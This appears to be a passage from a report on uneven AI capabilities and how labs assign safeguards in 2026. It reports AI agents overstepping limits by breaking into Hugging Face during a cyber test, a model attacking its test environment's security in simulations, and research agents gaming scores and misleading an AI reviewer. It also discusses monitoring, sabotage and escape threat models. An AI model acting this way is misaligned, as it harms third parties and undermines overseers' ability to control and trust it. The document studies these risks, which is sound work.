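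OpenAI's definition of Critical suits a system with uneven capabilities. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI's explanation of its Astra decision closely follows the wording of the first condition, which a model can meet through technical skill alone, even if it is poor at strategy. If OpenAI had required both conditions, weak planning could have delayed its strictest safeguards, as it does under the minimum rule.

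### An attack during a test

In July 2026, before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical, its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym, not running in a product that customers were using. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the incident (August 2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them.

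Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the incident and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments. Astra was also the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the agents that broke in had not been designated Critical.

This exposes a gap between OpenAI's two levels. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, but only a Critical model also needs them during development. The harm occurred during the development of a model below Critical, so the framework did not require safeguards at that stage. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack, so adequate safeguards probably already existed. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its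 protections.

The incident also weakens the argument by Morris and colleagues that very jagged systems are less likely to escape human control because they depend on people to fill their gaps. The agents had one another but no human accomplice, and many copies of a system can make up for a weak step. In the ten-step example from *On Jaggedness*, a system with one weak step completes the task 18 percent of the time. If ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 percent.

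The calculation does not apply in every setting. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. One failed attempt may also alert a defender, who can then stop the rest. The argument about jagged systems is strongest where a system cannot do a step at all, because running a thousand copies will not help. It is weakest where a system does one step unreliably but can retry unnoticed.

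Breaking into one company is also much easier than surviving outside human control, which would require a system to obtain computing power and money and avoid discovery for a long time. Poor long-term planning might still prevent that. The agents' apparent motive fits the "Golem Problem" better than it fits a plan to escape. They were very good at attacking software and pursued a narrow goal, their score, even though this harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

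A capability profile also omits what a system is inclined to do. OpenAI later gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests. Astra never did. If this result holds outside the simulation, Astra was less dangerous in that situation even though it is better at hacking. But OpenAI designed the test after an incident it wanted to avoid repeating, so Astra may behave worse in situations nobody has thought of.

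### AI research: a threshold without a model

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's published judgments suggested that AI capabilities in AI research lagged behind those in biology and cyber. In the September system card, Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.1 was well below the level of its human researchers and engineers, and judged the model's ability to speed up the company's research to be in line with existing trends.

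METR had doubts about such judgments even before then. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research earlier than Anthropic's argument assumed.

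Anthropic's current policy allows for that possibility. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that there are two ways to meet the policy's AI research threshold. One requires a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other requires AI progress at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity.

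An AI system with uneven capabilities is likely to meet the threshold for pace first, because people can still do the parts of the research that it does badly.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers, computing power and the use of AI. They mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models' progress since October 2025 with progress before then.

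| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment about well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for why its figure is lower when it includes other developers. Scores for Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate for Anthropic also depends on models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three such models between July and October.

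Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by growing its training compute faster. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal when progress first sped up in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and does little research entirely on its own.

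In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This may be exaggerated, but it could be true even if the pace of research only doubled. If AI does a share *s* of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/12) times as fast, which equals 2 when *s* is about 55 percent. People who find AI extremely useful for half their work may therefore be describing the same change that the benchmark index measures.

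METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

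Anthropic had reported in August that progress was less than twice as fast. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's own later estimate, so no measurement of this kind could settle whether the models had crossed it.

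In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On November 10, it told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research.

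Mowshowitz rejects the judgment about Claude Mythos 5.2. Ajeya Cotra of METR had also interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The disagreement is partly about what the threshold applies to. Testers can check whether a single model helps novices, but a company's pace depends on all its models, including those it never releases, as well as its staff and computers.

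One advantage of relying on a forecast is that it can trigger safeguards in time. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them will recognize an acceleration late. Anthropic warned investors in October that this might happen, and added a week later that it had happened before. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if they see it.

### Expected and observed order

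The level-based plans of 2023 to 2025 contain few predictions that can be checked against this record. None includes a predicted order for when AI would become dangerous in biology, cyberattacks and AI research. In its first policy, for example, Anthropic did not predict whether dangerous help with weapons or the ability to operate without people would come first. The frameworks with separate thresholds ranked dangers within each domain, but not across domains.

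The record conflicts with some assumptions in *The Checklist*. Bowman's second chapter begins when AI could replace people in every remote job, including AI research. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, so by Bowman's definition the industry was still in the first chapter in November 2026. By then OpenAI had a model with Critical cyber abilities, and AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. Bowman did require safeguards in the first chapter that would hold even against a system trying to cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI had not fully met this condition in its tests.

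*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, was a more specific forecast that described a fictional American company's progress month by month. It is a scenario rather than a list of predictions with probabilities, but its dates are clear enough to check. In late 2025 the company has a model that is a good hacker and could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. AI makes the company's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027 with its newest model, and four times as fast by March 2027.

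The scenario was broadly right that AI would give dangerous help with biology and hacking before it transformed research. Its date for biology is close to the dates of the first precautions, though Hong and colleagues found little sign that the models of mid-2025 could get novices through the laboratory work. Its date for hacking is a few months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It did not predict which of the two dangers would come first.

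In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz interprets METR's report as putting Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario in AI research. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR estimated the pace of all capability progress, while *AI 2027* gives the pace of algorithmic progress alone, so comparing them requires a conversion. The scenario assumes that algorithms account for about half of all progress. If AI makes that half *M* times as fast, total progress is 0.5 + 0.5*M* times as fast.

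METR's central estimate is that the overall pace of progress doubled, with AI responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. AI alone would then make progress 1.8 times as fast, which gives an *M* of 2.6. The scenario does not reach 3 until January 2027, so Anthropic would indeed have been slightly ahead in October 2026. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Those figures give an *M* of about 1.5 or 4.2, which would put Anthropic either more than half a year behind the scenario or about five months ahead of it.

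## 2026: whether AI can help with alignment research before it becomes dangerous

OpenAI's Superalignment plan and *The Checklist* both depend on a period in which AI is good enough at alignment research to be useful but cannot yet overpower the people supervising it. By late 2026, AI had become dangerous in some fields while still falling well short of human researchers, so it is unclear whether there will be such a period for every kind of research the plans need.

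In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect a period when AI can help with alignment research before it becomes dangerous. In the preceding essay in his series, he called using AI labor to improve society's ability to handle the alignment problem "AI for AI safety". He is most afraid of a feedback loop in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. He wants AI labor to speed up safety work too.

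His milestone is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could solve the whole alignment problem without AI help, they could also build this AI first and use it to solve the rest, probably faster. He expects any AI capable of taking control from people to be capable of top-level alignment research too, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. Someone would therefore probably have AIs capable of this research for at least some time before people lost control.

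This argument does not establish how long the window would last. It is also weaker for a jagged system, which might defeat its overseers by hacking while still being poor at choosing research questions. Such a system could put off its own alignment problem until later. Carlsmith worries most that developers might have a system capable of alignment research but be unable to get trustworthy work from it, for example because it sabotages the research.

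### Wide, closed or split

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of alignment research. Empirical research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments show whether an idea works. Conceptual research depends much more on argument, and people can often check it only by thinking about it. The hypothetical cases below give the number of years until AI acquires each ability.

| Case | Empirical research | Conceptual research | Overpowering overseers | Window |
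|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 years for empirical work, 4 for conceptual |
| Closed | 5 | 6 | 4 | None |
| Split | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 years for empirical work, none for conceptual |

An uneven profile can produce any of these cases. The window is wide if AI becomes a good researcher but stays poor at long-term planning. It is closed if hacking and persuasion improve before research skill does. In the split case, AI does much useful work but cannot safely take over the questions that planners left for last.

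Carlsmith thinks empirical work could rescue the split case. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to supervise AI, detect sabotage and predict how training will affect behavior. Better methods would help people trust AI with conceptual work sooner. In the table, two years of empirical work would have to bring the 6 below 4.

### Why checkable work improves first

A developer can train a model to write code by running its programs and rewarding those that pass tests. Rewarding good judgment about which safety questions matter is much harder, because the answer may take years to appear and experts disagree in the meantime.

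In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) call tasks with clear standards of success "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. If people reward work that looks right to them, training will favor the mistakes they are least likely to notice. This could produce a convincing but false safety assessment, even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

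They expect fuzzy tasks to be more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment researcher cannot safely release a suspect model to see whether it causes a disaster, so the researcher has to judge how much can be learned from substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

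Combining the evidence also takes judgment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that share an unnoticed assumption, each suggesting that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the chance that it is doing so starts at 50 percent, and ten independent papers each halve the odds, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if the shared assumption has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the papers would prove nothing, the chance is about 5 percent, some 50 times higher.

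A member of AISI's alignment team argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that a key question is whether AI can automate alignment research as fast as capabilities research. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that it cannot, because capabilities developers can ultimately check their progress against something as objective as revenue and can recover from failed attempts. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that problems with checking work also slow capabilities research, which gives companies a reason to solve them, but he concedes that the solutions may come too late.

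### Ten failures with a score

An earlier Anthropic study found that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one measurable problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten known alignment failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

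For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

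The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing a failure in only one setting.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

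Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which favors methods that scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed errors, the top one would on average score more than two and a half standard deviations above its true quality. The results on unseen benchmarks are good evidence that the methods work, but it remains uncertain how far they surpass what people could do.

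The improvements may also have made the models worse at following instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times.

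One experiment came closer to the plans' idea of AI aligning its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 percent on a behavioral audit covering the same ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 thus did much of a job that people had already done, and it worked on failures they had defined.

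Chen and colleagues say their method is limited because a superintelligent system might fail in ways nobody has seen before, and the agents would then have no benchmark to improve on. They also warn that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so experiments on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

Some agents cheated even though the scoring was clear. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them unchanged models that an agent had resubmitted to try for a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of these became a reported result, but cheating could be harder to prevent if agents were better at hacking. For example, an automated alignment researcher as good at hacking as the agents that broke into Hugging Face might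 attack the systems that keep its test data secret.

### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that had no benchmark to improve on. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other concerned how a model for tabular data can detect that its data have changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each. A researcher from each original team then graded the agents' paper.

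The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, needing help only with a bug in the software that ran them. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to run into errors they could not resolve. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

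The agents did badly when those ideas failed. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that human graders later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half their budget for model use unspent. A rerun of the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that system spent its budget too fast.

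Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and that the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They released the reviews and most of the logs so others can check their judgment.

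Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 as the main research model, which makes them useful to compare. The model found methods that worked on all ten failures when it had a quick score to guide it. In the other study, which had no such score, it could run the experiments but could not turn them into a good paper. Improving a small model is also an easier standard to meet than satisfying a leading conference, but the results still fit the split case in the table. They give little reason to expect that AI systems at this level could do the open-ended alignment research that plans leave for later, though they don't show how long the weakness will last.

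### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

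People still had to steer the agents, intervening at least once over the preceding six months in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention may be anything from a small correction to a change of direction, so this figure does not measure how much of the thinking people did. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, and fuzzy research tasks are especially likely to be among them. The figures also cover AI research in general. They are therefore good evidence that agents can save researchers time, but weak evidence about the agents' judgment in alignment research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called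 for a slowdown at the same time.

### Whether narrow help is enough

On an optimistic reading, AI does not need good judgment about research questions as long as people supply that judgment. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. An agent in their study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a small team could test far more ideas.

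David Africa, who graded the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues, also expects this division of labor. He thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. As AI makes experiments easier to run, researchers with good judgment become more valuable. He adds that a sudden jump in AI reasoning could automate some of their work too.

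But people may not be able to make all the judgment calls themselves. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a task that seems well defined, such as testing a model for bad behavior, involves many small decisions about what to look for and how to interpret the results. An agent that runs a thousand experiments makes more of these decisions than anyone can review.

A skeptic can also accept that AI helps alignment research and still doubt that it makes people safer, because the same skills speed up capabilities research. Suppose the necessary alignment research would take *W* years at the old pace, and AI would become able to overpower its overseers in *T* years. If AI makes alignment research *a* times as fast and capabilities research *c* times as fast, researchers finish in time only if:

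*W*/*a* ≤ *T*/*c*

If *a* and *c* are equal, AI does not change which comes first. If *c* is larger, AI can cause the danger to arrive before alignment is solved. Suppose alignment needs six years of research and the danger is ten years away without AI's help. AI then takes over half the work in alignment and three quarters of the work in capabilities, and does its share almost instantly. Alignment research goes twice as fast and takes three years, but capabilities research goes four times as fast, so the danger arrives in two and a half years.

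No study here measures *a* for alignment research as a whole. The mechanism Bowkis and colleagues describe suggests that *c* will be larger than *a*, at least while AI learns best from work that is easy to check. The engineering skills that Kirgis and colleagues observed are useful for both kinds of research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on capabilities had roughly doubled.

Developers can influence both numbers by giving alignment researchers more computing power or by slowing capabilities work. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if automation succeeds. One difficulty is that computing power freed from one model can go to others. In August, in the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the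 decline. A developer that restricts work to give alignment research more time therefore also has to decide where the freed computing power goes.

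## 2026: ways of assigning safeguards when the order is unknown

A developer that cannot predict which dangerous ability will come first can still decide in advance how to respond to each one. Several rules for choosing these responses were in use or under discussion in 2026. Developers usually combine them, because each rule works well for some kinds of systems with uneven abilities and badly for others.

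### One trigger for each domain

The simplest rule gives every dangerous ability its own threshold and safeguards, so nobody has to guess whether cyber or biology will come first. The safeguards for ability *i* start as soon as *p*ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ, whatever the system's other scores are. The jagged system from the earlier example gets strict cyber safeguards at once and none for planning.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists four thresholds and, for each one, the protections the company recommends to the whole industry.

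| Threshold | When a system reaches it | Recommended protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| New chemical or biological weapons | It can replace one of the few specialists whom a well-funded team would need | Roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND |
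| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, and it has broad access and some ability to act alone and covertly | No separate level, but limits on what the AI itself can reach |
| Automated research | It replaces or dramatically speeds up large teams of top researchers | Roughly RAND's fourth level |

Separate triggers help only with abilities that someone has listed, and this list still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

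Separate triggers are nonetheless easier to fix than levels. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 without redefining the others. In the same revision, it stopped treating early signs of autonomy as an automatic reason for ASL-3 safeguards, because it had concluded that the degree of autonomy it chose in 2023 did not need them. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each ASL before reaching the one below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels."

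### Protections that cover the whole model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, so developers usually protect the weights by the maximum rule, applying the strictest security standard that any ability requires at its current score. By Anthropic's table, a model that had crossed the thresholds for both known weapons and automated research would need roughly RAND's fourth security level, because the automated research threshold requires it.

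Applying the rule means comparing security requirements, and the most serious danger does not always require the strictest security. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's refusals) than from theft.

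The reasoning is plausible, but a thief could also publish the weights, and then everyone would have an unguarded copy. The model's refusals would not last long. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200 of computing power. Anthropic made the change in the same month it first applied the standard to a model, so outsiders have reason to examine the argument closely.

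Strict security for one dangerous skill also slows down staff who work on harmless ones. A developer can avoid some of this slowdown by leaving dangerous material out of the training data of models that do not need it. If a model already has the skill, the developer has no partial protection that would slow staff down less.

### When something else does the weak step

Separate triggers can miss a danger that depends on several abilities. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps, and success at one does not affect the chances of success at the others. The chance of completing the attack is then the product of those three chances.

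| Hypothetical case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Model improves at its strong steps | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Model improves at its weak step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 41% |
| A person or another system does the weak step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65% |

A developer that watched only for new peaks in capability would worry about the second row, where the danger hardly changes. In the third row, step 3 is still the model's worst, but the attack is ten times as likely to succeed as before. In the last row, the model has not changed, but its weakness no longer protects people because something else makes up for it.

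Testing each party separately would not reveal the problem either. If the person in the last row could complete each of the other two steps only one time in ten, that person would succeed alone 0.8 percent of the time. The model succeeds alone 4 percent of the time, but together they succeed 65 percent of the time.

A trigger for combinations should therefore count the help a model is likely to have. Let *q*ⱼ be the model's chance at step *j*, and *r*ⱼ the chance of the best helper it could realistically find. Safeguards start when the product of the larger of the two at each step,

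*P* = max(*q*₁, *r*₁) · max(*q*₂, *r*₂) · … · max(*q*ₖ, *r*ₖ),

passes a chosen limit. This is only a rough guide. Real steps are rarely independent, since an early mistake can ruin later ones, and partners do not always know which of them is better at what.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is an existing trigger of this kind, but it has no numbers. A system reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on its own and for subterfuge. None of these has to be exceptional. People decide how much to rely on a system and what it can access, so a company can keep a system below the threshold by giving it less to do.

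The drawback is the number of possible combinations. Ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody can test them all at every degree of strength. Developers can reduce the work by starting from a few ways harm could happen and listing the steps each requires, as Google DeepMind does for its thresholds. They will still miss ways nobody has thought of.

They also have to repeat the exercise when conditions outside the model change. Anthropic allows the first safety arguments for this threshold to depend heavily on what models cannot do. Such an argument can stop being valid as soon as another company releases a tool that does the step the model cannot do.

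### Acting before the tests are conclusive

Tests take time and give uncertain results, so a developer may want to add safeguards before a score reaches the danger threshold. Suppose a model's measured score is *x*, the true score could be higher by *e*, and the model could gain *g* before the next test. The safeguards should start when:

*x* + *e* + *g* ≥ *d*

When progress is uneven, each ability needs a margin based on its own rate of growth. If cyber ability becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the test's error is 5 points and the model gains 6 points between tests, the safeguards should start at 69. But if 6 points is the average gain across all abilities and cyber ability gains 20, they should start at 55.

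OpenAI tightened safeguards on Astra while its assessment was still preliminary. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company wrote that after a few days of results, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already tightening isolation, access and monitoring, and that it paused work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements.

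When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Because of the earlier commitment, it published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. Testers can usually agree that one model is more capable than another long before they agree on whether it has crossed a threshold.

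The margin is hard to choose. Anthropic's first policy set it at a factor of six in effective compute, which the company dropped in 2024. It disclosed that in one domain it had never designed its tests to establish the margin, because its methods could not predict capability growth with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that numerical predictions might become necessary later. It also lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

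Early action can also become less effective if the uncertainty is never resolved. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February. The available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove it, which made the thresholds a poor basis for public agreement about when to act.

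Acting early still makes sense when the precaution is easy to reverse. OpenAI restricted work on Astra for a few weeks while it finished testing. If the tests had come back negative, the company would have lost some time. A company that waits for proof cannot undo a theft or an attack that happens in the meantime.

### Abilities nobody listed

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five conditions for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not meet all five conditions go into "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. These include acting alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, and undermining safeguards.

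Nobody can enforce a threshold without a test, so it is reasonable to require that a risk be measurable. But this requirement leaves the least protection against the abilities that are least understood. Fifteen months after OpenAI put "undermining safeguards" in a research category, its agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

A general trigger turns on broad protections when a model is capable enough overall, or when something surprising happens, even if nobody can say which ability is dangerous. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from August 2026, OpenAI required close monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI had not applied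 it to the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to the company's chief scientist, it had underestimated what that model could do.

This trigger is a capability level defined by a particular model instead of by "human-level" ability. Using such a level is more defensible here than in the plans of 2023, because monitoring is useful whichever ability turns out to be dangerous. The trigger can still miss a system that is weaker than Sol overall but better at one dangerous skill. OpenAI also needs its separate thresholds for that case, with the general trigger as a backup for what they miss.

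### Arguments in place of lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third policy, of February 24, 2026, changed both the form of the safeguards and the strength of the commitment.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for each ASL. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and uses the ASLs only to describe protections it already has. At each threshold, it wants developers to make a strong argument that certain people, or the AI systems themselves, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For automated research, the argument has to cover states that might steal the weights, insiders up to the chief executive, and the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. The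 change suits uneven systems because a developer can build its argument around the strengths and weaknesses its model actually has.

Anthropic's August risk report, for example, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. They include claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its threat models are sufficient. If a new model were unexpectedly good at acting covertly, a reader could see which claim had failed and which still stood. The company concedes that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale and that its models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Either would weaken several claims at once.

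Anthropic's commitment became weaker. The company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and said it could not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It would delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts only while Anthropic's lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. According to TuttoTech, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping while others continued could let the developers with the fewest protections set the pace.

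Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July and changed the wording of the AI research threshold in two of them. The July version clarifies how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace and AI doubles it, the overall pace is the same as before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, since the trend may continue. But if whatever was slowing research went away, the pace could double without any improvement in AI, much as the three-step attack becomes likely once somebody else does the weak step.

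In November the company announced that it had met this threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has activated part of its policy. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behavior. Outside review is required when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The announcement didn't name a model, so it is somewhat unclear when that requirement takes effect.

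### A review at each stage of use

The danger from a model also depends on what it can access. A model that excels at hacking may do little harm on a computer with no outside connection. Developers can therefore choose safeguards based on a model's access, and make a new safety argument each time that access expands.

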